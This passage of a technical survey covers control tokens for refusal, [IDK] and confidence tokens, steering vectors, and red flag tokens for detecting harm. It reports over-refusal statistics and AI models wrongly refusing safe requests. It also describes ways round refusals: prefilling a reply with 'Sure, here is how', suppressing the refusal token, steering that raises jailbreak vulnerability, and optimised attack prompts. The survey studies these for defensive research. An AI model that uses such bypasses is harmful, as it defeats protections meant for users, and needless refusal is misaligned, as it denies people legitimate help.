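Guard models offer a rough comparison. These are separate language models that label a prompt or response as safe or unsafe, usually by predicting a single verdict token. Unlike refusal tokens, they classify without steering the response. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, found average calibration errors of 14.4% to 28.5% for six guard models on prompts. They note that people typically consider an error above 10% poor. Newer models do somewhat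 better. Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, tested 13 guard models, including their own, and found average calibration errors of 8.8% to 25.8% across seven benchmarks.

By these standards 0.13 is ordinary and 0.08 is good. But Jain and colleagues tested the token on queries from the same dataset as its training refusals, whereas Lek and colleagues used benchmarks they had kept out of their own model's training. Calibration often gets worse on unfamiliar material. WildGuard, the guard model with the lowest average calibration error on prompts in Liu and colleagues' tests, had an error of 4.4% on one benchmark and 33.8% on another. On prompts designed to get past safety training, it had an F1 of 92.8% and a calibration error of 34.9%, so a model can classify well and still give misleading probabilities.

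Calibration also depends on the proportion of requests that call for a refusal. In the CoCoNot test queries it is about 73%, far more than most services would see. Suppose a token is perfectly calibrated on those queries and gives a request a probability of 0.5. If only one in ten requests deserved a refusal, and the requests that did and didn't deserve one were otherwise similar to those in the test, the correct probability for that request would be about 0.04. A developer should therefore recalibrate on realistic traffic before interpreting a threshold as a literal probability.

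Liu and colleagues found that guard models tend to be overconfident, with most of the probabilities from several models between 90% and 100%. Overconfidence also makes a refusal threshold harder to tune. If a model gives nearly every request a refusal probability close to 0 or 1, thresholds between 0.1 and 0.9 all produce much the same behaviour, and the developer has to adjust the threshold in very small steps near 0 or 1.

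### Switching the token off on XSTest

*XSTest* (2023) introduced a test of whether models refuse safe requests that superficially resemble unsafe ones, such as a question about how to blow up a balloon. The test contains 250 safe prompts and 200 unsafe ones. The paper attributes many false refusals to oversensitivity to particular words. Since the prompts don't come from CoCoNot, they show whether the refusal token works on another dataset.

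Jain and colleagues compared a model with a single refusal token in normal use with the same model when it could not write the token:

| Prompts | Refused with the token available | Refused with the token switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Safe (250) | 16.4% | 5.6% |
| Unsafe (200) | 90.5% | 63.5% |

Only the token changed, while the prompts and the model stayed the same, so the token must have affected the text. Agreement between tokens and text could not have established this. Switching the token off eliminated 27 of the 41 false refusals and 54 of the 181 correct refusals.

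It also left 127 refusals of unsafe prompts. Unsafe prompts followed by [respond] were rare in training, and in most of these cases the prompt had more influence than the token. The refusal token changes the model's behaviour considerably but doesn't fully control it.

A developer who wants fewer false refusals would rarely switch the token off. Doing so cut the false refusal rate by about 11 percentage points, but it also cut the share of unsafe prompts refused by 27 points. A higher threshold would keep the refusals the model is most certain about. How well this works depends on whether safe prompts with alarming words get lower refusal probabilities than unsafe ones.

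Lek and colleagues revealed XSTest prompts to the guard models gradually, from left to right, and found that the probability of "unsafe" often jumped from low to nearly certain when an alarming fragment appeared. They attribute this to training that concentrates on a single verdict token, which a model can learn to predict from a few telling words. Their alternative scores how well each label explains the whole text, and it had a lower average calibration error than any of the other 12 models. A refusal token is also a verdict at a single position, so it may have the same weakness, although the model that writes it also learns to write the response.

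The model still refuses some unsafe prompts without the token, which offers some protection if someone suppresses it. Unlike the deliberate backup that William_S proposed, these refusals arose by accident, so the developer did not choose which unsafe prompts they cover. The whole scheme assumes that users cannot write the control tokens themselves.

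## Refusal categories inside the model: probes and steering vectors

A model computes the probability of a refusal token from its activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers produce as they process a prompt. Anyone with access to the model's internals can read or change those vectors without adding a token, so it isn't obvious what a trained token contributes. Studies from 2026 seem to disagree about this. One found separate, usable directions for each kind of refusal in a model trained with category tokens, while another found that eleven kinds of refusal all respond to effectively a single control.

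### Probes and steering vectors

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained on a model's activations. If h is the activation vector at some layer and position, the probe computes

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

A researcher fits the vector w and the number b to labelled prompts and leaves the model unchanged.

A refusal token is itself close to being a probe. Let u be the output row of [refuse] and v the output row of [respond]. If only these two tokens matter, and h is the vector that the output matrix receives, the probability p of [refuse] satisfies

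ln(p / (1 − p)) = (u − v)·h

This is a linear probe with w = u − v and a logit bias as b. Unlike an ordinary probe, the token comes from training that adapts the whole model, and the model writes the result into its own context.

A probe may fit its training prompts without finding a meaningful direction. Khindkar and Povarova (2026) point out in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* that any linear classifier can separate their groups perfectly, because they used only ten prompts per category in a space of 3,584 dimensions. Showing that the direction is meaningful requires held-out prompts or experiments that change the activations.

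To change activations, researchers often use a difference of means. They average h over prompts that the model should refuse, subtract the average over prompts it should answer, and scale the result to length 1. Adding this vector r during generation gives

h′ = h + αr

where α sets the strength. A vector used this way is called a steering vector.

Cosine is the usual measure of how alike two directions are. It is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. Unrelated directions in a space of a few thousand dimensions typically have cosines within a few hundredths of zero, so a cosine of 0.5 is a substantial overlap, even though the angle is 60 degrees.

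### Reading a state without controlling it

A direction that reveals a decision may not be able to change it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, using Google's Gemma 2 2B and questions about invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". From the fifth layer on, a probe separated invented names from real ones perfectly, even on questions left out of its training. The model still made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented names.

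Adding the difference-of-means direction made the model refuse less often, so it made up more answers. Galeone and colleagues also built a refusal direction from the output rows of words such as "cannot". Its cosine similarity with a detection direction built the same way was only 0.12. Tilting the detection direction 15 degrees towards the refusal direction worked better. On a harder set of questions, refusals of obviously invented names rose from 40% to 73%, and refusals of plausible inventions rose from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused one of 55 real questions.

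For output format, by contrast, a single direction could be used both to detect whether Gemma would wrap its JSON in code markers and to prevent it, since adding the direction removed the markers every time. But Galeone and colleagues warn against using the cosine between directions to predict what can be steered, because independently built directions for format were also nearly perpendicular.

If a control token has separate input and output rows, the same direction doesn't have to both classify and steer. The output row classifies, the input row steers, and generating the token connects them because the token is then fed back as input. Steering requires finding a direction that already has the desired effect, whereas fine-tuning can train the model to link the token to that effect.

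### Steering a model that has category tokens

In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) extracted a steering vector for each refusal category from a Llama 3 8B model fine-tuned with category tokens. The model appears to be the one from Jain and colleagues' experiments. During use, a linear probe predicts whether the prompt calls for a refusal, and the program steers the model towards or away from refusal based on that prediction.

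Both parts had precedents. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* had used "condition vectors" to decide when to steer, and *Towards Inference-time Category-wise Safety Steering for Large Language Models* had built category-specific vectors without extra training. The new element was a model trained with category labels.

Alagharu and colleagues also tried a low-rank version, which replaces the separate vectors with one learned correction. In the code for *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, this correction is U(Vᵀz), where z is the activation vector. Vᵀz measures z along a few directions, and U turns those measurements into the vector to add. Training rewards the right refusal behaviour and penalises other changes to the model's predictions.

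The benchmark site Wizwand lists the resulting refusal rates, shown below. The rates for requests the model should refuse come from *Refusal Evaluation on CoCoNot Orig* (2026). The rates for harmless requests come from *Over-refusal Evaluation on CoCoNot Contrast* (2026), *Over-refusal Evaluation on WildGuard Unharmful* (2026) and *Over-refusal Evaluation on XSTest Safe* (2026).

| Prompts | Tokens only | With category steering | With low-rank steering |
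|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoNot, should refuse | 94.0% | 96.1% | 95.1% |
| CoCoNot contrast, should answer | 11.9% | 1.6% | 7.1% |
| WildGuard, harmless | 9.5% | 1.1% | 3.8% |
| XSTest, safe | 28.0% | 3.6% | 5.2% |

On the 379 contrast queries, false refusals fell from about 45 to 6, while correct refusals rose by two percentage points. The steered system must be better at telling the prompts apart, because moving a threshold can't produce both changes. The obvious source of the improvement is the probe, which was trained separately.

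If so, the steering vectors may not be essential. A developer could use the probe's classification to force [respond] or a refusal token, and comparing this with steering would show how much the vectors add. The probe's test may also have been easy, since the project's training code loads data from CoCoNot and WildGuard. The drop on XSTest is probably better evidence that the method works on unfamiliar prompts.

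Alagharu and colleagues write that training with refusal tokens "induces" the separable directions, which is harder to establish. Their code appends category tokens to the prompts and records activations at the final token. If that token is the category token, the activations will differ between categories partly because the inputs do. The natural control would be a model fine-tuned on the same refusals without the tokens.

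They also transferred the low-rank correction to other models with the same architecture, with mixed results. In the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct, refusals of harmless WildGuard prompts fell from 11.2% to 5.1%, but refusals of safe XSTest prompts rose from 8.4% to 11.2%. Correct refusals on CoCoNot rose only from 26.5% to 28.2%, apparently because the correction couldn't replace training on CoCoNot's unusually broad definition of what to refuse.

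### Eleven directions with similar effects

Joad and colleagues looked for category directions in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B, none of which had category tokens. Five of their eleven directions correspond to the CoCoNot categories. The others cover topics such as hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice, along with false refusals from XSTest.

In Gemma, directions for different refusal categories typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. Directions computed from separate samples of the same category had average cosine similarities of about 0.97 or more, so sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories. A model evidently doesn't need category tokens to have distinct category directions.

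The effects of steering were much more alike than the directions themselves. Joad and colleagues tested every direction on the same 200 prompts, half of which called for a refusal. As they increased the steering strength, correct and false refusals rose together, until Gemma refused nearly every prompt whichever direction they used. They conclude that the directions give nearly identical tradeoffs and act as one shared control.

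That conclusion fits the strong settings best, but a model that refuses everything can't reveal much about differences between directions. Weaker steering in Llama shows some:

| Steering in Llama | Correct refusals | False refusals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 26% |
| Incomplete requests, α = 1 | 46% | 30% |
| Humanizing requests, α = 1 | 55% | 31% |
| Help with crimes, α = 1 | 60% | 31% |

At this strength, all eleven directions gave false refusal rates between 30% and 34%, but the directions for safety topics produced more correct refusals than most of the others. I would not rely on the exact numbers.

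Joad and colleagues chose the prompts so that the unsteered model would refuse half of each group, but in this run it refused 44% of one group and 26% of the other.

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* used optimisation to search for refusal directions and found several that seem to control refusal independently of one another. A difference of means is only one way to choose a direction, and it may tend to pick up whatever the categories share.

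### Where the reason for refusing appears

The choice of direction had a clearer effect on wording. When Joad and colleagues steered Gemma along the Humanizing direction, every refusal of a harmful request cited the model's nature or limits. With the direction for incomplete requests, 76% of the refusals treated the request as unclear. The pattern was weaker in Llama, where the Humanizing direction most often produced ordinary safety language.

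Khindkar and Povarova examined this effect more closely in Gemma 2 9B. They found an angle of about 75 degrees between a direction for harmful requests and one for questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?" They then added a harm direction while the model responded to ten questions about itself that it already refused. Words about harm and safety rose from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens, compared with at most 2.2 when they added random directions of the same size. The refusal rate stayed above 80%, so the harm direction mainly changed how the model refused.

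The reverse experiment had a much smaller effect, and ten prompts is a very small sample. Still, the results agree with Joad and colleagues' finding about style. Steering also had a side effect on harmless questions. When Khindkar and Povarova activated features associated with harm, the model refused 8 of 50 such questions, and in one case it described learning Spanish as potentially dangerous.

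Son, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, suggest why steering might change the style more than the decision. They wrote 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. One prompt might ask for the phone number of someone who doesn't exist, and another for a real person's private number. The other two are similar requests that the model should answer.

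Across six models, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were most alike at a layer in the first half of the network, where their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79. They differed markedly only in the last layers. Son and colleagues describe this as committing to a refusal and then specifying the reason.

A probe trained on safety refusals identified knowledge refusals with 80% to 86% accuracy, but a probe trained on knowledge refusals was only 58% to 63% accurate on safety refusals, where guessing would give 50%. A set of prompts was included only if all six models handled it correctly, so the results may not hold for borderline cases.

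These cosines are higher than the ones Joad and colleagues found, perhaps because matched prompts cancel out differences in topic. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) found that a difference of means can capture the topic of the prompts as well as refusal, and that a probe on a late layer mostly detected the opening words the model was about to write. Some of the differences between kinds of refusal in late layers may therefore be differences in wording.

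If the reason for a refusal emerges only in later layers, a category token should be able to use it, because the model computes the token's logit from the final layer. Joad and colleagues steered Gemma and Llama near the middle of the network, where the shared part of refusal is probably strong. Son and colleagues suggest that selective control requires acting on later layers, but that may be difficult with a simple steering vector. When Khindkar and Povarova steered later layers of Gemma, the text became garbled at lower strengths than when they steered earlier ones.

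### Do tokens give more independent control?

The experiments on tokens and on steering vectors measured different things. Suppressing a category token has an effect only on prompts where the model had a good chance of writing it. Jain and colleagues found that suppressing a token reduced refusals mainly in the matching category, but much of that selectivity came from the token's role as a classifier. Joad and colleagues added each steering vector to every prompt, so no classifier determined where it applied.

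Joad and colleagues also pooled the test prompts, so their results can't show whether the Humanizing direction affects Humanizing requests more than others. They mostly measured increases in refusal, while Jain and colleagues measured decreases. When Joad and colleagues did test decreases, the effects differed more between categories. Interventions aimed at safety refusals left the models refusing roughly 30% to 50% of the other CoCoNot requests.

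The probe that Alagharu and colleagues added gives steering vectors a classifier too. The rates above show that this improves refusals overall, but not that each vector controls only its own category.

Category tokens probably offer more independent control than a vector added to every prompt, mainly because the model chooses a token separately for each prompt. It is less clear that they work better than vectors added only to prompts selected by a good classifier. Researchers could test this by adjusting each token and each vector in turn in one model and recording the change in refusals for all five categories. Each adjustment would need to change the total number of refusals by the same amount. Researchers could also test a model trained on the same data without tokens to see whether the tokens were necessary.

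### Other ways to control refusals

In a table, Jain and colleagues rank refusal tokens above system prompts, control codes, self-reflection and activation steering. The ranking is reasonable for a developer who is already fine-tuning a model and wants to adjust its refusal rate later.

A system prompt, a standing instruction placed before the conversation, needs no training. But it has no numerical setting, so the developer can adjust it only by rewording it and testing again. A control code for refusals would require a separate classifier to choose it. With self-reflection, the model judges each request by assessing the request or its own draft. This usually requires generating extra text, whereas a refusal token needs only one position.

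Whether refusal tokens work better than activation steering depends on the kind of steering. Joad and colleagues' results favor tokens over a fixed vector, because a strong enough vector makes the model refuse almost everything, while a threshold on the token is more selective. But Alagharu and colleagues' steering with a probe did better than the token-trained model by itself. A fair comparison would tune the token's thresholds on the same data as the probe.

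Steering has other weaknesses that favour tokens. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (2026) compared several methods on models with up to 8 billion parameters. Steering reduced false refusals but made the models considerably more vulnerable to prompts designed to get past their safety training. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) found that steering along a single direction had a much weaker effect on refusals in models that write out their reasoning before answering. Neither study tested refusal tokens, which could have similar problems.

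Using a steering vector requires changing activations while the model runs, which companies rarely let outside customers do. Adjusting a control token requires only access to its probability or a logit bias, but someone must first have trained the model to use the token.

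## Tokens for uncertainty: [IDK] and confidence tokens

Refusal tokens are trained on requests labeled by whether a model should decline them. Uncertainty about facts is harder to label because one model may know a minor politician's birthplace while another doesn't. Two methods therefore use the model's own mistakes as labels. One trains the model to write an [IDK] ("I don't know") token in place of an answer. The other trains it to write one of two confidence tokens after its answer.

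### How [IDK] learns from wrong guesses

Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024), in *I Don't Know*, continued the pretraining of existing models on ordinary text, without any questions or labels. Normally the training target at each position puts all its probability on the token that really comes next. They changed this target whenever the model's top guess was wrong, moving a share λ of it from the correct token to [IDK]:

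λ = Π × (1 − p_correct / p_top)

Here p_correct is the probability the model gave the correct token, p_top is the probability of its top guess, and Π is a cap, set to one half. The loss at that position is

L = −(1 − λ) ln p_correct − λ ln p_[IDK]

Suppose the text is "Paris is the capital of France", and for the last word the model gives "Germany" a probability of 0.5 and "France" 0.2. Then λ = 0.5 × (1 − 0.2/0.5) = 0.3, so the target is 0.7 for "France" and 0.3 for [IDK]. If "France" had been the top guess, λ would be 0 and the loss would be the usual one.

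The cap keeps λ below one half, so [IDK] gets a smaller share of the target than the correct token at every position. It can still become the model's most likely output, because the correct token varies from text to text while [IDK] stays the same. For example, a model that can't tell ten politicians apart might give one city a probability of 0.5 as the birthplace of each, and nine other cities 0.05 each. If each city is right for one politician, λ is 0.45 for nine of them and 0 for the tenth. Averaged over all ten, the target is about 0.41 for [IDK], 0.1 for the top city and less for each of the others.

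The uncertainty factor λ in Cohen and colleagues' method is highest for confident mistakes, which are arguably the most important ones to catch. It is 0.49 when a model gives a wrong token a probability of 0.9 and the correct one 0.01, but near 0 when the model spreads its probability almost evenly over fifty tokens, so it doesn't quite measure uncertainty.

When the top guess is correct, the loss adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p_[IDK]). The penalty is 0.11 if [IDK] has a probability of 0.1, and 2.3 if it has a probability of 0.9. Without the cap and the penalty, training collapsed and the model put most of its probability on [IDK] everywhere.

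### Results on Mistral 7B

The largest model in the experiments was Mistral 7B, which Cohen and colleagues trained on about a billion tokens. They then asked it to complete factual sentences, many made from quiz questions. Precision is the share of attempted sentences that the model completed correctly, and recall is the share of all sentences that it completed correctly. The two are equal for a model that attempts every sentence.

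| Method | TriviaQA: precision | Recall | F1 | PopQA: precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 35.5 | 35.5 | 35.5 |
| Confidence threshold | 70.4 | 41.1 | 51.9 | 64.6 | 20.6 | 31.2 |
| Semantic entropy | 68.5 | 52.5 | 59.4 | 68.7 | 20.4 | 31.5 |
| [IDK] | 72.5 | 52.0 | 60.6 | 78.1 | 20.5 | 32.5 |

Dividing recall by precision gives the share of questions that a model tried to answer. On TriviaQA, the model with [IDK] tried about 72%, and wrong answers fell from 48% of all questions to 20% with no loss of recall. It probably didn't keep exactly the same correct answers, because when Cohen and colleagues checked 200 of the [IDK] model's failures by hand across five datasets, they found that the original model had answered 9% of them correctly.

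On PopQA, which has more questions about obscure subjects, the model attempted only about 26% of the questions. Wrong answers fell from 64.5% of all questions to about 6%, but correct answers also fell, from 35.5% to about 20%, and so did F1. That would be a good trade in a medical reference tool, where a wrong answer can do harm, but a bad one where a wrong answer is no worse than none.

The confidence threshold in the table needs no training. It accepts an answer if the answer's first token has a high enough probability. On PopQA it gave the same number of correct answers as [IDK] but about twice as many wrong ones. The semantic entropy baseline samples several answers, groups them by meaning and abstains unless more than half fall into one group. It came closer to [IDK], with an F1 between 0.3 and 1.7 points lower on the five datasets. The main advantage of [IDK] over semantic entropy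 is that [IDK] needs only one answer.

Mistral trained on the same text with the ordinary loss scored about the same as the original model, so the extra training text doesn't explain the gains.

Recall collapsed in the two smallest models, which had 70 million and 160 million parameters. At one point the larger of the two predicted no tokens correctly. Cohen and colleagues traced this to the starting probability of [IDK], which was so small that the computer rounded it to zero, making the loss and its gradients enormous. Small size alone can't be the cause, because the method worked on BERT, an older model of about 110 million parameters. Cohen and colleagues suggest starting with a bias towards the new token. *Catch Your Breath* (2025), which uses a "don't know" output to request a pause, did this by giving that output a prior probability of 0.9 at the start.

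It is less clear that the training makes a model's activations a better guide to whether its answers are correct. *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty* (Cohen, Fahn and de Melo, 2025) reports that linear probes trained to predict correctness from activations were more accurate on average for the [IDK] version of Mistral than for the original. But with the best layer chosen for each of the 16 datasets, the paper's figures average 67.3% for the [IDK] version and 68.9% for the original, and the [IDK] version was ahead on only seven. The training may mostly give the model a way to express uncertainty that its activations already encoded.

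### The same loss in fine-tuning

Pretraining on a billion extra tokens takes a lot of compute. *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) uses the same loss in supervised fine-tuning, where facts that are new to a model can teach it to make things up. Its token is called [REJ], and the cap is again one half.

The probability of [REJ] steers the text, although the model never writes the token. The program keeps eight candidate texts as it generates and lowers each candidate's score by the average of −ln(1 − p_[REJ]) over its tokens. A candidate with a [REJ] probability of 0.5 at every token loses 0.69, and one with 0.1 loses 0.11.

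With Llama 3 8B, accuracy on PopQA was 39.0%, compared with 32.3% after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.2% before fine-tuning. On TriviaQA it was 66.5%, better than ordinary fine-tuning (64.1%) but slightly below the original model (67.0%). The comparison models used greedy decoding, so some of the gain may come from searching over eight candidates.

### Confidence tokens after the answer

Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, let the model answer first. Their method, called Self-REF, works as follows:

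1. The base model answers every question in a training set.
2. A program adds [CN], for confident, to the end of each correct answer and [UN], for unconfident, to the end of each wrong one. It may discard some of the wrong answers.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on these examples and masks the loss on the text of the wrong answers, though not on the [UN] after them. The model learns to flag such answers without learning to give them.
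4. In use, the model writes an answer, and the program reads the probabilities of the two tokens at the next position.

The confidence score is

c = p([CN]) / (p([CN]) + p([UN]))

If c is below a threshold, the program can reject the answer or pass the question to a stronger model, which is called routing.

Discarding wrong answers inflates the score. Suppose the base model gets a certain kind of question right half the time, and the developer keeps only a quarter of its wrong answers. Correct answers then outnumber wrong ones four to one in the training data, and a well-fitted model will give a score of 0.8. As with refusal tokens, this matters mainly if a developer reads the score as a literal probability.

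### Routing and rejection results

Chuang and colleagues routed questions from two small models to Llama 3 70B and looked for the smallest share they could route and still match the large model's accuracy. The middle column shows the strongest alternative, which fine-tunes the small model and uses the probability of its answer as the score.

| Test | Llama 3 8B with Self-REF | Llama 3 8B, answer probability | Mistral 7B with Self-REF |
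|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (57 subjects) | 39% | 90% | 70% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 49% | 70% | 50% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 65% | 70% | 75% |
| MedQA (medicine) | 40% | 80% | 70% |

Passing 39% of the MMLU questions to the large model roughly halved the time per token compared with using it for every question. These rates make the small model look somewhat better than it is, because it was fine-tuned on each task and the large one was not. The comparison with the middle column is fairer, and it shows a big advantage on three tests and a small one on mathematics.

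The score worked less well on unfamiliar questions. When Chuang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on OpenbookQA and tested it on MMLU, it had to pass 70% of the questions to the large model to match that model's performance, up from 39%. They describe the decline as slight, which is fair for Mistral, whose rate rose from 70% to 75%, but not for Llama.

To test rejection, the researchers removed the correct option from half of the multiple-choice questions in MMLU and OpenbookQA, so every remaining choice was wrong. For both small models, Self-REF best balanced rejecting these questions against keeping the intact ones, although its training had included no questions without a correct option. Some rejections of intact questions may have been sensible, since the model would have answered some of them incorrectly.

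Good routing didn't require good calibration. For Llama on MMLU, Self-REF had a lower expected calibration error than the answer's probability (0.040 against 0.081) but a much higher cross-entropy (11.5 against 0.6). Cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes, so some of Self-REF's scores must have been wrong and extremely close to 0 or 1. In one published failure, the model answered a computer science question incorrectly and marked its answer as confident.

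### Does it matter where the token goes?

In the notation used for refusal tokens, [IDK] estimates p(c | x) from the prompt alone, while a confidence token estimates p(c | x, y) from the prompt and the answer. Neither has much influence on later text. [IDK] appears only in the training targets and never in the model's input, so a model with separate input and output rows learns nothing about what should follow it. When Cohen and colleagues tested their model on summarisation, they ignored the token. A confidence token comes after the answer is complete, and the program determines what happens next. By contrast, the model is trained on thousands of examples of the text that should follow [refuse].

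A token that comes after the answer can be based on more information, but the program has to generate the answer first and hold it back from the user. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) tested whether the extra information helps. It fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on questions with their correct answers, and added an [IDK] token to any question that the base model had failed in all five attempts. One version put the token before the answer and another put it after. The rates for wrong answers in the token-first version can be calculated from the published accuracy and precision.

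| Dataset | Position of [IDK] | Correct answers marked | Wrong answers marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | Before | 26.8% | 77% |
| HaluEval | After | 11.4% | 56% |
| MedQA | Before | 45.2% | 76% |
| MedQA | After | 21.6% | 51% |
| SciQ | Before | 15.6% | 50% |
| SciQ | After | 3.7% | 22% |

*What Models Know, How Well They Know It* concludes that the later position is better because the model can take its answer into account. But the later token marked fewer answers of both kinds, much as a higher threshold would. A standard measure called d′ can separate an improvement in telling the two kinds apart from a change in threshold. It subtracts the false alarm rate from the hit rate after converting both to positions on a normal curve, and under simple assumptions it doesn't change with the threshold. It is 1.36 at both positions on HaluEval and 1.02 at both on SciQ. On MedQA, it is 0.82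 at the earlier position and 0.81 at the later one.

The position seems to have changed how often the model wrote the token, with almost no effect on how well it distinguished right answers from wrong ones. This makes sense for short factual answers, which a model has mostly determined before it writes them. The result might be different for mathematics, where a model can work through a problem and detect an error.

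A third version replaced the whole answer with [IDK]. Its accuracy on MedQA was 7.5%, compared with 18.5% for the version that put the token at the end. Many of the answers it withheld would have been right. A developer who keeps the answer and adds a warning can still decide later whether to show the answer.

### Newer models and simpler signals

There seems to be no direct re-test of Self-REF on newer models, but related work suggests that developers should compare it with simpler alternatives. *Zero-Shot Confidence Estimation for Small LLMs* (Nguyen, 2026) tested the probability that models with 7 to 8 billion parameters assign to their own answers. On unfamiliar questions, this signal had an AUROC (the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one) of 0.72 to 0.83. Routers trained on labelled examples scored 0.51 to 0.56, barely better than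 guessing. Those routers judged the question alone, so the result isn't evidence against a token that follows the answer, but it does make Llama's weaker transfer from OpenbookQA to MMLU more of a concern.

Much smaller models may lack a usable signal of this kind. *Do small language models know what they don't know?* (2026) found that token-level confidence did not predict their mistakes, but agreement between several sampled answers did. How well routing works also depends on the larger model. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), confidence-based routing helped on two benchmarks but was close to random on a third, where even large models answered fewer than 30% of questions correctly.

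Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, raise a more basic objection to training a model to abstain. A model can look more reliable just by answering fewer questions, so they compared methods at the same answer rate. They focused on TruthRL, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers most, wrong answers least, and abstentions in between. About 84% of TruthRL's abstentions were on questions that the original model, before this training, would have got wrong. Semantic entropy, applied to the original model, had practically the same percentage. TruthRL's remaining advantage came from giving better answers.

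Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend training a model only for accuracy and leaving abstention to a separate confidence estimate with an adjustable threshold. They didn't test [IDK] or Self-REF. Their complaint that training fixes the answer rate applies less to these methods, because a developer can set a threshold on either token's probability. But the comparison at equal answer rates would still be useful for [IDK], because its lead over semantic entropy was small.

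Other recent methods use reinforcement learning to teach models to state their confidence, often in ordinary words or numbers. In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025), the model writes "sure" or "unsure" after its answer, and the program treats "unsure" as an abstention. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains numerical confidence scores for a risk level that the user chooses. A reserved token remains useful when the model should be able to stop partway. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adds a token that the model can produce at any point in its reasoning to end generation. The program then either declines the question or passes it on. The developer controls how often the model stops through the reward for stopping, which is fixed during training.

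## Red flag tokens: a warning that can appear anywhere in an answer

A refusal token commits the model to answering or refusing before it writes any of its reply, but some harm only appears later. Suppose a user asks for a scene in which a chemist boasts to a rival. The model might keep the boasting vague, or it might fill the speech with working instructions for a poison. Both replies fit the prompt, so even a perfect classifier of the prompt could only give the probability of a harmful reply.

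Users can also easily bypass a decision made at the first position if a service lets them write the opening words of the reply. If they write "Sure, here is how", the reply is already past the position where the model would produce [refuse], and models tend to continue in the direction they have started.

*A Generative Approach to LLM Harmfulness Detection with Special Red Flag Tokens* (Xhonneux, Dobre et al., 2025) trains a model to write a reserved token wherever its output is harmful or about to become harmful. The token's probability at position t is p(flag | x, y_<t), where x is the prompt and y_<t is the reply before that position. The model already computes this probability at every position, so monitoring it adds almost no computation.

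### The three parts of the loss

The training data include harmful requests x with harmful replies y. For each pair, the training program picks a position i in the reply and inserts the flag there. A cross-entropy loss teaches the model to predict it:

L_flag = − Σ_j ln p(flag | x, y_<j), for j from k to i

Here k is the earliest position allowed. The sum trains the model to predict the flag at every position from k to i, which worked better than training it only at i. With k = 0, however, the model learns to flag immediately after the request. It then classifies the prompt, and the flag's probability also rises at the start of refusals. For Mistral, Xhonneux and colleagues set k to 16 to reduce this problem.

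The other two parts limit how much the model changes. Both use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution p is from another, q:

KL(p, q) = Σ p ln(p / q)

It is zero when the two are the same. One term, D_after, compares the text the model predicts after the flag with what the original model would have predicted without it. The other, D_benign, compares the new and original models on harmless conversations. The full loss is

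L = 3 L_flag + D_after + 8 D_benign

To keep the change small, red flag training adds one token to a harmful reply and preserves the rest. Ordinary safety training replaces the whole reply with a refusal, and Xhonneux and colleagues argue that such a large change damages the model's other abilities.

They draw i from a geometric distribution, which favours early positions. If the chance of stopping at each position is q, the flag loss reaches position j with probability (1 − q)^j, ignoring the end of the reply. With q = 0.05, for example, the probability is 60% for position 10 but only 0.6% for position 100. Stopping early leaves more text for D_after to preserve, but it also gives the model little direct training in flagging harm deep in a long reply.

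### Why the alarm goes off at 0.001

Xhonneux and colleagues raise an alarm if the flag's probability passes a threshold at any position. The threshold is 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5, and 0.01 for Mistral. A provider could instead wait for the model to write the flag.

These probabilities can be small because the flag only has to rise clearly above its usual level. It doesn't have to be more likely than the next ordinary word, which is often nearly certain in the middle of a sentence. The original model gives an unused token almost no probability, and D_benign keeps it that way in harmless conversations. If the usual level is one in a million, 0.001 is a thousandfold increase. Greedy decoding would still never write the flag, and sampling would write it in only about 10% of replies if its probability were 0.001 at each of 100 positions.

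Checking every position also creates more chances for a false alarm. If each token of a harmless reply had an independent 0.01% chance of triggering one, a 1,000-token reply would trigger at least one about 10% of the time. Developers should therefore choose the threshold by testing it on whole replies of realistic length.

### Tests on three small models

The harmful training examples came from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, with 32 harmful replies per request. The 5,000 harmless prompts came from Alpaca. In the main test, which used 159 new harmful requests, a defence was successful if the model refused or the flag passed its threshold.

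The defence was nearly perfect when attackers wrote the opening of the reply or asked for up to 16 samples. It also did well when another language model repeatedly reworded the request. It was much weaker against prompts attackers had optimised using the model's weights, though the defended model still resisted these better than the original did. Its scores on general tests of knowledge and science stayed close to the original model's.

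The harmless test set contained 119 everyday prompts and 40 worded like the harmful prompts. That is too few to show that the false alarm rate is very low, because a true rate of about 2% could still produce zero alarms in 159 prompts. If one request in 1,000 were harmful, a 2% rate would produce about 20 false alarms for each real one. That might be acceptable if an alarm triggers a second check, but not if it blocks the reply.

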